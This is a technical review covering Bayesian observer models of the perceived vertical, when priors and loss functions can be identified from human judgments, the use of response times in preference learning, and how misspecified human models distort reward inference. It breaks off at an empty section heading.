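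Three Bayesian models have been fitted to Mittelstaedt's curve over the full circle of tilts. The first assumes constant noise. The second lets noise vary, but its observer uses only the noise level at the sensed angle, which keeps the likelihood symmetric. The third uses the full asymmetric likelihood. Their root-mean-square errors were 6.0, 5.3 and 0.6 degrees, respectively.

Only the model with the asymmetric likelihood reproduced the Müller effect. But the misfits are weak evidence of this, because the repulsive bias in Mittelstaedt's curve is only about a tenth of a degree, and missing it would add almost nothing to a misfit of 5 or 6 degrees. Most of the improvement in fit must come from matching the much larger errors elsewhere on the circle.

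### A better fit without the repulsive bias

Glasauer and Medendorp then fitted the model to published settings from six people and to the variability of those settings. They tried four shapes for the prior and compared them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), another score that penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower. Their original choice, a von Mises distribution, which is the counterpart of a bell curve for angles, scored worst, at −351.1. A mixture of a bell curve and a flat distribution scored −351.4, and a bell curve wrapped around the circle scored −360.4. A t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but can have heavier tails, scored best, at −384.5.

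| | Von Mises prior | t prior |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | −351.1 | −384.5 |
| Width of the prior (standard deviation) | 18.3° | 15.0° |
| Utricle noise, in units of gravity | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| Saccule noise, in units of gravity | 0.216 | 0.149 |
| Saccule noise divided by utricle noise | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Typical misfit to the line settings | 4.16° | 3.39° |
| Clear Müller effect | Yes | No |

The better-fitting version of the model no longer produces the effect the model was built to explain. Changing the prior also nearly doubled the estimated noise of the utricle and cut the saccule's by about a third, although the settings and the rest of the model were the same. The two versions would therefore give different estimates of what a person's ears had signaled.

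An observer's accuracy would hardly depend on which of the two priors they had. In a simulation of a million tilts drawn from the von Mises prior, an observer with that prior had a typical error of 3.91 degrees, and one with the t prior had 3.95. Glasauer and Medendorp see this as a sign that perception is robust. It also means that a researcher can't work out which prior people have by asking which would make them more accurate.

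### Measuring the prior directly

The prior is supposed to reflect how people normally hold their heads, which researchers can measure without asking anyone for judgments. In a study first published in 2022, Willemsen and colleagues had six people wear motion sensors while walking, running, climbing stairs, sitting and standing. Their heads were close to upright on average, with a standard deviation between 6.3 and 10.3 degrees, but large tilts were much more common than in a bell curve.

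A t distribution described these tilts well. Its shape parameter ν, which is lower when the tails are heavier, ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 across the six people. When Willemsen put a t prior with ν = 3.4 into the model of Clemens and colleagues, the model fitted the original judgments far worse than it did with a bell curve. The fit improved steadily as ν rose toward 300, where a t distribution is practically a bell curve. Letting otolith noise vary freely with tilt didn't fix the measured prior's poor fit.

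The t prior that won in the 2026 comparison doesn't contradict this. Its ν was 94, so it was also almost a bell curve. Its advantage over an exact bell curve probably comes from people who were nearly upside down, where even slight differences in the tails matter. Both studies suggest that people's judgments don't reflect the heavy tails that the sensors recorded.

Willemsen suggests that noise in the nervous system may smooth the record of past tilts into a shape closer to a bell curve, or that the brain may not use natural head tilts as its prior for this task. The recordings may also be unrepresentative, because they lasted minutes and included no lying down, which people do for about a third of their lives. *Natural statistics of human head orientation constrain models of vestibular processing*, which reports recordings of people during unconstrained activities, presents measured tilts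 as more promising priors.

Fitted priors don't agree closely with each other either. The average standard deviation was 12.5 degrees in the study by Clemens and colleagues, 6.5 in the one by Alberts and colleagues and 9.1 in the one by Stapel and Medendorp. These studies tested different people, but if the number measured a general expectation about head tilt, one would hope that the largest group average wouldn't be nearly twice the smallest.

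Willemsen and colleagues also tried an asymmetric otolith likelihood, which fitted worse than the symmetric one. This is at most indirect evidence against Glasauer and Medendorp's explanation. Willemsen and colleagues kept the eye term in the model, assumed that noise grows linearly with tilt, and took the most probable value as the observer's response. An asymmetric likelihood may produce no Müller effect when the response is chosen that way.

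### Which measurements would separate the explanations

Researchers have three main explanations for the Müller effect, and each points to something they could measure apart from the settings.

| Explanation | What produces the bias | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Eye rotation | The brain doesn't fully allow for the eyes rolling in their sockets | Each person's eye roll at each tilt, and settings made by hand without a visual line |
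| Neck signals | The sensed angle between head and body distorts the setting | Settings at the same head tilt with the neck straight and bent |
| Sensor noise | The saccule is noisier than the utricle, which makes the likelihood asymmetric | Each person's sensitivity to motion along the axis of each organ |

The fitted values are a problem for the eye explanation. The term should include only the part of the roll that the brain fails to allow for, so it can't be larger than the roll itself. Alberts and colleagues report an observed range of eye roll of 0 to 15 degrees. In the original fits, the term was 17 degrees or more for five of the seven people, reaching 27 for one, and was 0 and 1 for the other two. In at least some people, then, the term must include something other than eye rotation.

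Settings made by hand give mixed evidence. Eye roll should distort a visual line but not a rod that someone aligns by touch. *Prolonged Static Whole-Body Roll-Tilt and Optokinetic Stimulation Significantly Bias the Subjective Postural Vertical in Healthy Human Subjects* notes that earlier studies found over- and underestimation of tilt in visual settings but not in settings made by touch. The absence of the Müller effect in touch settings fits the explanation that eye roll causes it. But eye roll can't explain why the Aubert effect is absent too, so the two tasks may differ in more than the effect of eye roll. De Winkel and colleagues found that participants who pointed by hand overestimated small body tilts, though they were looking at a room at the time.

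Müller suspected that the eyes and the neck caused the bias. Noise alone in the neck signal can't explain it, because averaging a noisy signal with the other cues would still leave the estimate short of the true tilt. The signal would have to be wrong in a consistent direction, or the brain would have to misuse it. Most experiments don't test this, because they tilt the whole body in a chair with the neck straight. Bending the neck while holding the head's tilt constant would leave the otolith signal unchanged, so any change in the bias would have to come from the neck or the body.

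Some independent evidence supports the sensor noise estimates. The utricle has more hair cells than the saccule, and people detect sideways motion along the utricle's axis at 0.65 centimeters per second but need 1.2 along the saccule's. The ratio of these thresholds, 1.8, is in the right direction and is closer to the 2.9 of the better-fitting model, which shows no clear Müller effect, than to the 8.0 of the model that does. The comparison is only suggestive, because motion thresholds may not carry over to the noise in sensing a steady tilt.

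Glasauer and Medendorp propose checking whether people with a larger gap between the two thresholds also differ in their settings of the vertical. Their model also predicts that the Müller effect should shrink slightly when people choose between clockwise and counterclockwise instead of adjusting a line, because the best response is then the median of their belief, not the average. A fixed error from the eyes would be the same in both tasks. The predicted difference is small, so comparing thresholds is probably the better test. A study that measured eye roll and both thresholds in the same people could fix those values before fitting any settings, leaving the prior much less room to compensate for errors elsewhere in the model.

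## When the parts of an observer model can be recovered from data

Developers who collect ratings of AI answers rarely have separate measurements comparable to eye roll or motion thresholds, so they usually have to rely on the judgments alone. In *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) work out what judgments alone can determine about a Bayesian observer who estimates a single quantity, such as the angle of a line. A model is identifiable from a kind of data if enough of that data would single out one setting of its parts, which here are the observer's noise, prior and loss function.

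### Reading off the noise and the prior

In their model, an angle θ produces an internal signal F(θ) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The function F is the encoding. Where F is steep, a small change in the angle changes the signal a lot, so the observer can tell nearby angles apart. Fisher information measures how precisely the signal pins down the angle:

J(θ) = F′(θ)² / σ²

The observer's sensory error is roughly 1/√J degrees. Doubling √J halves the smallest difference the observer can reliably detect.

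To find J, a researcher can compare a person's reports of two lines, one at angle θ and one rotated slightly further, by h. With no rotation, the report for the second line is the larger one half the time. Hahn and colleagues prove that

√J(θ) = √(4π) · (the rate at which this probability rises as h increases from zero)

If one degree of rotation raises the probability from 50% to 57%, √J is about 3.54 × 0.07, or 0.25 per degree, so the sensory error is about 4 degrees. Neither the prior nor the loss function changes the order of the reports, because a larger signal leads to a larger estimate whatever the observer expects. The researcher therefore doesn't need to know either one.

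The prior shows up in the average error. For an observer who minimizes squared error, and as long as the noise is small,

bias(θ) = (1/J) · (log prior)′ + (1/J)′

where a prime means the slope with respect to θ. The first term pulls estimates toward angles that the observer considers more likely, and the pull is stronger where the noise is greater. The second term pushes estimates toward angles where the noise is greater, whatever the prior. Glasauer and Medendorp's explanation of the Müller effect relies on the same push.

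A researcher who knows J can subtract the second term from the measured bias and solve for the slope of the log prior. Suppose the sensory error is 4 degrees everywhere, so that 1/J is 16 and the second term is zero. If reports at some angle are 0.8 degrees too low on average, the slope is −0.8/16, or −0.05, so the prior falls by about 5% per degree there. Repeating this at every angle gives the shape of the whole prior.

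The same approach works for any known loss function in which the penalty for an error is its size raised to a power p. Squared error has p = 2 and absolute error has p = 1. An observer with a high p mostly tries to avoid very large errors. In one simulation with squared error, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shape of both the encoding and the prior.

### When a prior stands in for a loss function

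Researchers often don't know p. Changing it changes the size of the second term in the bias formula, and a different prior can exactly cancel that change. If all the judgments come from one low level of noise, an observer with prior₁ and exponent p₁ is indistinguishable from one with exponent p₂ and

prior₂(θ) ∝ prior₁(θ) · J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

An observer who always reports the most probable value counts as p = −1 in this formula.

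Suppose a person has a flat prior and minimizes squared error, and √J is twice as high for vertical lines as for diagonal ones, so J is four times as high. The table shows what a researcher would infer about this person's prior under different assumptions about the loss.

| Assumed loss function | p in the formula | Inferred prior for vertical, relative to diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Only an exact answer counts | −1 | 0.35 |
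| Absolute error | 1 | 0.71 |
| Squared error (correct) | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth power of the error | 4 | 2 |
| Eighth power of the error | 8 | 8 |

All five rows fit the judgments equally well. Depending on the assumed loss, the researcher could conclude that the person expects vertical lines eight times as much as diagonal ones, or only about a third as much. More trials under the same conditions help little. In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, even 40,000 trials at one noise level weren't always enough to identify the right exponent. The inferred prior is the same for every assumed loss only if J is the same at every angle, because multiplying the prior by a constant doesn't change its shape.

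Researchers modeling the perceived vertical have fixed the loss function in advance, but they haven't all chosen the same one. Their fitted priors may disagree partly for that reason.

In *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) had already warned that different combinations of prior, likelihood and loss can produce indistinguishable behavior. They assumed specific formulas for the encoding, prior and loss, whereas Hahn and colleagues allow any smooth encoding and prior.

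A similar confound arises when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) considers people who throw or slide something toward a target and tend to fall short. They may believe that targets are usually close (their prior), or they may mind overshooting more than undershooting (their cost function). In 100 simulated datasets, knowing the cost function made estimates of the prior more accurate, and vice versa. In real data from a person trying to produce a given force, the inferred prior changed greatly with the assumed cost function.

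The rater who picked the longer medical answer poses the same problem. They may have expected detailed answers to be right more often, or thought that leaving out a warning was the worse mistake. In *Inferring perceptual decision making parameters from behavior in production and reproduction tasks*, Neupärtl and Rothkopf (2021) note that researchers often assume symmetric costs for convenience, which would rule out the second explanation without testing it.

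### Adding a second level of noise

Hahn and colleagues prove that judgments at two low levels of noise determine the encoding, the prior and the exponent p for almost every model of this kind. An experimenter can change the noise by showing a line more briefly or at lower contrast. They only need to know that the noise differs between the conditions, not how large it is in each.

The bias formula helps explain why the two noise levels should be far apart. Both of its terms are proportional to the noise variance, so two confounded models still predict the same bias, to a first approximation, when the noise changes. But the formula leaves out smaller effects that grow faster with noise. A slight adjustment to the prior can compensate for these effects at one noise level. Because the observer has only one prior and each level needs a different adjustment, no single adjustment can compensate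 at both.

In simulations, increasing the number of noise levels from one to four seemed to help more than doubling the trials. Straub and colleagues found a similar benefit in a simulated task where responses fell short partly because responding took effort. They could estimate the prior and the penalty for effort well from 45 trials at each of two noise levels, but less well from 90 trials at either level alone. The benefit is easier to explain in this task, because the prior matters less as perception gets clearer, while the penalty for effort stays the same.

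One exception is common in practice. People's judgments of duration roughly follow Weber's law, so their noise grows in proportion to the duration and is constant on a logarithmic scale. Researchers often combine this encoding with a lognormal prior, which is a bell curve on the same scale. Changing the loss function then has the same effect as moving the center of the prior, at every level of noise. For example, an observer who minimizes squared error and has a prior with a median of 800 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 0.25 in log units will respond exactly like one who minimizes absolute error and has a prior with a median of 825 milliseconds and the same standard deviation.

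Hahn and colleagues suggest changing people's prior by first getting them used to a different mix of durations. When they simulated people who had adapted to durations with two common values instead of one, four noise levels were enough to identify the loss function. Nobody has yet tried to identify the loss function this way with real people.

### Judgments of angle and duration

To test their predictions, Hahn and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues in which people saw striped patches and reproduced their angle. Each patch appeared for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds. When the model was fitted separately to 1,000 trials from each exposure time, the encoding was nearly the same in all five fits, apart from its overall scale. People perceived horizontal and vertical patches more precisely than diagonal ones, and the pattern matched discrimination thresholds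 from an earlier study. This is good evidence that one noise level is enough to recover the encoding.

The loss function was harder to identify. With 2,000 trials from a single exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst exponents usually differed by less than 5. The difference could exceed 20 when the 2,000 trials were split between two exposure times that gave very different amounts of information. Fits to all 9,936 trials favored a high exponent, such as 8, and a nearly flat prior. People therefore behaved as if they mainly wanted to avoid very large errors. If this is right, a researcher who assumed squared error and used one exposure time would have wrongly inferred that people expect diagonal lines.

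The flat prior is plausible because it matches the angles people saw in the experiment. The high exponent has less support, since no one separately measured how heavily people penalize errors.

The second dataset came from Remington and colleagues, who had people reproduce time intervals at one level of noise. A Weber's-law encoding and a roughly lognormal prior described the judgments well, but every loss function fitted them about equally well. Hahn and colleagues then simulated the same experiment with four noise levels and still could not identify the loss function, as their theory predicts for this encoding and prior.

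### What the theorems assume

The theorems cover a single quantity on a line or circle. Hahn and colleagues expect them to extend to several dimensions but haven't proved it. This matters for rating AI answers, because their quality has several aspects that a rater may weigh differently. The results were derived for small noise, although simulations suggest that they also hold at realistic noise levels. The theorems also assume that the encoding keeps the same shape when the noise changes, but some simulations worked even when it didn't. Random errors in the response and occasional guesses don't affect the result.

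The theorems cover only symmetric losses, which is a more serious limitation for human feedback. A rater of medical answers probably doesn't treat unnecessary caution and missing warnings as equally bad. Straub and colleagues' simulations suggest that varying the noise can also help separate a prior from some other costs, but they don't prove this in general.

The theorems also assume that the person is a Bayesian observer trying to estimate the quantity in question. This assumption rules out most of the planner and reward pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument before researchers collect any data. Researchers can partly test the assumption by simulating judgments from the fitted model and checking that they show the same biases and variability as the real ones. A mismatch would show that the model is wrong, but even if the judgments match, the person may have a different goal from the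 one the model assumes.

### Users who misread their own experience

An observer who sees only people's choices cannot detect some of their biases. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown success rate. The user learns from the outcomes but may misperceive them. An AI system sees the user's choices but not the outcomes.

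They first consider a fixed distortion. The user registers a success as a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v, whatever they already believe. An option with a true success rate of μ then appears to succeed at the rate

ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

If μ is 0.4, u is 1 and v is 0.5, the option appears to succeed 70% of the time, so the biased user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the true rate were 70%. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on the choices alone can tell these two users apart better than guessing. In their simulations, several classifiers trained on up to 800 choices per user were right 50% of the time. An observer who also saw the outcomes each user experienced could tell them apart.

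Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident users are in an option, the less likely they are to register its failures, so they can keep choosing a bad option forever. Whether choices alone could reveal this bias is an open question, but Biechy and colleagues prove that an AI system can expose a strong enough bias by making the user's favored option fail many times in a row. A biased user keeps choosing the option after an unbiased user would have given up on it.

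In one simulation, the user initially expected the favored option to succeed 83% of the time, compared with 33% and 38% for two alternatives. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user would expect it to succeed only 23% of the time and would usually switch. That was enough to make biased and unbiased users behave almost completely differently, although the theoretical guarantee requires 260 failures. When users could choose freely and the system caused failures only when they picked the favored option, the test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced about 10 failures instead of 16.

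The simulated bias was extreme. At the starting level of confidence, the biased user would register only about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for some weaker biases, but for others 600 rounds weren't enough. The test can fail completely when the distortion is fixed. For example, if biased users always notice failures but miss some successes, forced failures look the same to them as to unbiased users.

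No real people took part, and Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures would be far too disruptive in real use. People would become frustrated, lose trust in the system or stop using it. Unbiased users would face the failures too, because the system can't identify biased users in advance. The results would also be hard to interpret, since someone might switch out of annoyance or stay because they correctly believe that the option is good. Biechy and colleagues want to prohibit all made-up outcomes and recommend low-stakes studies in which people give consent and see real evidence against their beliefs. Varying how long people have to judge something is much less intrusive, because it doesn't require deceiving them about the results.

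### Response times as evidence

Developers could also learn more from each judgment by recording how long it took. People usually choose faster when they find one option much better than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows how response times can reveal preferences when choices are noisy.

Without assumptions about the noise, even a clear majority for A doesn't show that people prefer A on average. Suppose 60% of raters like A slightly more, by 1 unit, and 40% like B much more, by 3 units. A gets most of the votes, but the average preference is 0.6 units in favor of B. In this case, however, the votes for B should come faster. If a share p of the choices go to A, and p is above one half, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A is at least as good as B on average when, for every time t,

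F_B(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_A(t)

Here F_A(t) is the fraction of the choices of A that people had made by time t, and F_B(t) is the same fraction for B. With p = 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5. If people made 20% of the choices of A within ten seconds, they may have made at most 30% of the choices of B by then, and the same multiplier applies at every other time. The result requires only that stronger preferences produce faster choices, by whatever amount.

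Most work on reward models assumes more. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up noisily in favor of one option until it reaches a threshold a, and the person then chooses. If r is the difference in reward between A and B, the choices follow the usual logistic formula for reward models, with β = 2a, and

mean response time = a · tanh(a · r) / r

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that when a = 1 and choices of A and B are counted as +1 and −1, r equals the average choice divided by the average time.

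Response times are most useful when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found. If r rises from 3 to 4, the share choosing A rises only from 99.75% to 99.97%, a change that would be very hard to measure, but the average time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of estimates based only on choices can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes it grow much more slowly.

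Response times can also help when raters disagree. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices alone may not determine the average preference of a varied group, however many choices are collected. Its method weights each choice by its response time and recovers the average even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. The method assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before deciding. If some people decide faster because they need less evidence, it will overstate how much they care.

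Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) report in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple one-layer transformer can't correctly adapt to some new people from their choices alone, but can if it also receives their response times. The failure seems to come from the network, since logistic regression on one person's choices could recover that person's rewards under the same assumptions.

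Standard preference datasets don't record response times, and the times would need careful handling. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResponseRank* that response times depend on how fast each annotator works and how complex the task is, so their method compares times only within similar groups, such as choices by the same annotator. In simulations, it needed 61 to 83% as much data as a standard reward model to reach the same accuracy. Text length is also a problem when annotators compare AI answers, because a slow choice may only mean there was a lot to read.

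None of these methods removes systematic bias. Response times can show how strongly a rater leaned toward an answer, but not whether the reason was good. A rater who immediately picks the longer answer because it looks expert will seem to strongly prefer it. Agan and colleagues found evidence that people in a hurry may rely more on cues they wouldn't endorse, so speed can even be misleading.

### Varying the conditions of human feedback

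Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotations measure preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The results on observer models suggest that collecting ratings under several conditions is a practical way to learn more about what they measure. For example, a developer with a budget for 10,000 ratings could randomly assign raters to different time limits instead of giving everyone the same one.

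In the earlier example, a rater who used fluency as evidence of quality gave it more weight when hurried, but a rater who simply enjoys fluent writing would not necessarily do so. The three raters in the table give fluency the same weight when they have enough time, but they differ in how much they trust it as a sign of quality. The noise levels are otherwise the same as before.

| Why fluency raises the rating | Weight with enough time | Weight when hurried |
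|---|---|---|
| Only as evidence of quality | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Partly as evidence, partly for enjoyment | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Only for enjoyment | 0.27 | 0.27 |

More unhurried ratings would only make the estimate of 0.27 more precise. The hurried ratings easily separate the last rater from the other two, but telling 0.48 from 0.43 would take many more hurried ratings. The developer would still need a separate measure of how noisy hurried reading is.

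Most human feedback consists of comparisons, which may require more conditions. Hahn and colleagues find that two noise levels are enough for comparisons if people perceive one of the options almost perfectly, but that three are needed if they perceive both with noise, as a rater does when reading two unfamiliar answers. Early simulations also suggest that comparisons may need more trials than direct estimates.

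The calculation in the table assumes that hurrying doesn't change how much people value fluent writing. If they value it more when they are short of time, the weight on fluency will rise for that reason too, and the developer could mistake a real preference for a greater reliance on fluency as evidence.

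## What a wrong model of the judge costs

Any method that corrects for how people judge needs a model of the person, and that model will be wrong to some degree. It is misspecified if its form differs from that of the process that produced the judgments, and more data of the same kind won't fix that. In modeling how people perceive vertical, for instance, swapping one plausible prior for another nearly doubled the estimated noise of an inner-ear organ. Most research on how such mistakes affect a value learner concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner watches someone act over a series of steps and infers the reward they are pursuing.

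### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans warned that a learner trained only to predict people's actions may predict them well and still infer the wrong values. In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted something else, such as the walk.

Suppose coffee is worth 5 to this person, the walk −1, and staying home 0. Every evening they think there is a 90% chance that the café is open. The trip is then worth 0.9 · 5 − 1 = 3.5, and the logistic formula with β = 1 gives a 97% chance that they go. They go equally often whether the café is open or closed, because they can't tell. A learner that assumes they can tell will infer that coffee makes no difference to them.

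| | Actual person | Learner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of coffee | 5 | 0 |
| Value of the walk | −1 | 3.5 |
| Chance of going, without knowing whether the café is open | 97% | 97% |
| Chance of going, knowing it is closed | 27% | 97% |

Data from another year of evenings would only make the learner more certain that coffee is worthless. The mistake would show up once the person could check the opening hours.

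A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger pack. A learner that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulated navigation tasks, some mistakes of this kind did no harm on average, because they helped the learner as often as they hurt. In the worst cases, the learner inferred the opposite of the true reward. This can happen when the person would have preferred every other option the learner thinks they had.

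Predictive accuracy is especially misleading when people follow long-term plans. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes their real goal but is slightly wrong about the plan might miss two days and score 98%. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the first model, which is wrong about what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans point to a precedent in language modeling, where simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models that included grammatical structure.

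They also simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. One version assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After six days, it was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finished, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise. A version that allowed for people giving extra weight to immediate costs never became confident that she didn't care.

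Testing predictions in more situations would expose the mistake about the café, but not every mistake. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior across many situations but may still be false, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Two theorems about small errors

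These examples involve large mistakes about the person, but small mistakes can also badly distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a nearly correct model does lead to a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the person's actual action probabilities and the ones the learner assumes.

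The negative theorem applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and for every reward. Each observed action is the one this person was most likely to take. Yet the inferred reward can differ from the person's actual reward by an amount comparable to the whole range of possible rewards.

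In an illustration by Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward has one unknown parameter, θ. High numbers earn more reward when θ is near 1, and low numbers earn more when it is near 0. The person picks 1, so the learner infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but people with a θ near 0 hugely overvalue a tiny interval around 1. They rarely choose a number in that interval because it is so narrow, so the bias barely changes their overall behavior. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly where the data happen to be.

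The positive theorem bounds the error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

D is the divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from strong log-concavity, a condition that both the person and the model must satisfy. For each action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must bend downward everywhere by at least c, so the curve can't have two peaks. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla.

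Hong and colleagues give a simple case that breaks the condition. On a small grid, moving up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, and it is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6. If the best alternative is worth 6 and β = 1, a person choosing between the two moves up 88% of the time when θ is 2 or 8, and 27% of the time when it is 5. Seeing them move up therefore supports two very different values of θ, and a slight error in the model could switch the learner's estimate from one to the other.

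The logistic formula for comparisons satisfies the condition only if the difference between two rewards is bounded. With β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing A. If the unknown parameter is A's reward minus B's, and it stays between −1 and 1, the squared error is at most about 10 times D. If it can range from −3 to 3, the limit is about 44 times D. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the bound on the error itself requires cutting D to a quarter.

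Hong and colleagues also show that D is at most proportional to the size of the bias when the bias is shortsightedness or a false belief about how the environment responds to actions. But the multipliers can be enormous. Their grid experiments had five actions and a top reward of 3, and a reward one step later counted 0.98 times as much as an immediate one. For false beliefs about the environment, this gives a multiplier of about 75,000, which makes the guarantee almost useless for mistakes of a realistic size.

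The experiments were much more encouraging than these numbers. On the grids, simulated people headed for a distant goal past lava or settled for a smaller reward nearby. Some underestimated a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others were shortsighted. In a second task, simulated pilots landed a spacecraft while misjudging its engines or still learning to fly it. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person, and small model errors never produced large reward errors.

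Hong and colleagues then recorded landing attempts by 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching distant landing pads. They trained a policy to imitate these people and gave the learner a series of models of the pilot, ranging from a near-optimal one to the imitation itself. The learner inferred the landing pad's position more accurately as the model moved toward the imitation.

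This is good evidence that ordinary biases needn't be catastrophic, but the test was easy in two ways. The learner had only one number to infer in each task, and each improved model was made by mixing in more of the correct one. A psychologist who revises a theory of human judgment has no guarantee that the new version is closer to the truth.

### When irrationality helps the learner

Irrational behavior can be at least as informative as rational behavior. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different irrationalities and measured how much a learner could infer about their rewards. When the learner knew exactly how the person was irrational, most types of irrationality made inference easier, at some strength, than rational behavior did. The exception was a bias modeled on how people perceive gains and losses.

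Their driving example shows why. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so their behavior reveals little about what they want. A shortsighted driver merges if they care little about speed, but goes off the road to overtake if they care a lot. With four possible rewards, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the right one, while watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead gave it almost none.

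Random errors can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, however small the difference, so their choices show only which option is better. If someone's mistakes follow the logistic formula, the frequency of those mistakes also shows how much better it is.

All of this depends on knowing how the person is irrational. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume noisy rationality instead, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality did when the learner modeled it correctly. For example, someone who can see only a few steps ahead may take a small nearby reward because they never noticed a bigger one farther away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

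An approximate model was often enough. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength usually worked better than assuming noisy rationality, and so did mistaking one form of shortsightedness for another. These results fit with those of Hong and colleagues, who mostly studied what happens as a model gradually becomes less accurate. Leaving out a strong bias is a much bigger error. However, Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in their study, so every bias was of a type the researchers had thought of.

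### Learning the bias from data

If nobody knows which biases a person has, a learner could try to infer them along with the person's reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inferring both biases and reward without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also needed to assume either that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

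They simulated 12 people navigating mazes, half of them with random noise in their choices. In each half, one person was otherwise optimal and five had a bias such as overconfidence or shortsightedness. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with their rewards. The table shows how the methods did with the optimal, noiseless person. The first column of results gives the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by pursuing the inferred reward. The second gives the share of the person's actions that the method predicted correctly after the walls had moved.

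| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 98% | 26% |
| Learned planner, with some rewards known | 87% | 62% |
| Learned planner, starting from near-optimality | 89% | 64% |
| Learned planner, with neither assumption | 3% | 72% |

The method that predicted actions best was almost useless for finding the reward, while the one that predicted them worst found it almost perfectly. High accuracy was difficult because several actions were often equally good, but that doesn't explain why the order reversed. A developer who chose the method with the best predictions, even in new mazes, would have picked the one that was worst at finding the reward.

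Averaged over all 12 people, the learned planner earned 90% of the maximum when it was given some of the rewards and 86% when its training started from a near-optimal planner. The same kind of network earned 80% when the researchers trained it to model people as noisily rational and 67% when they trained it to model people as perfectly rational. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that using a neural network as the planner reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it.

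That conclusion depends on who is acting. The exact planner beat the learned planner with known rewards for all six noiseless people, including the five with biases. It did worse for five of the six noisy people, and earned only 9% with the one who was optimal apart from noise. A precise model can therefore work despite some systematic biases but still fail badly because it leaves out random mistakes.

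Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between flexible learning and relying on known human biases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes similar work, in which researchers use tasks with known rewards to estimate specific features of a person, such as β or their beliefs about how the environment works. Perception researchers similarly measure sensory noise in a separate task.

### What later work changed

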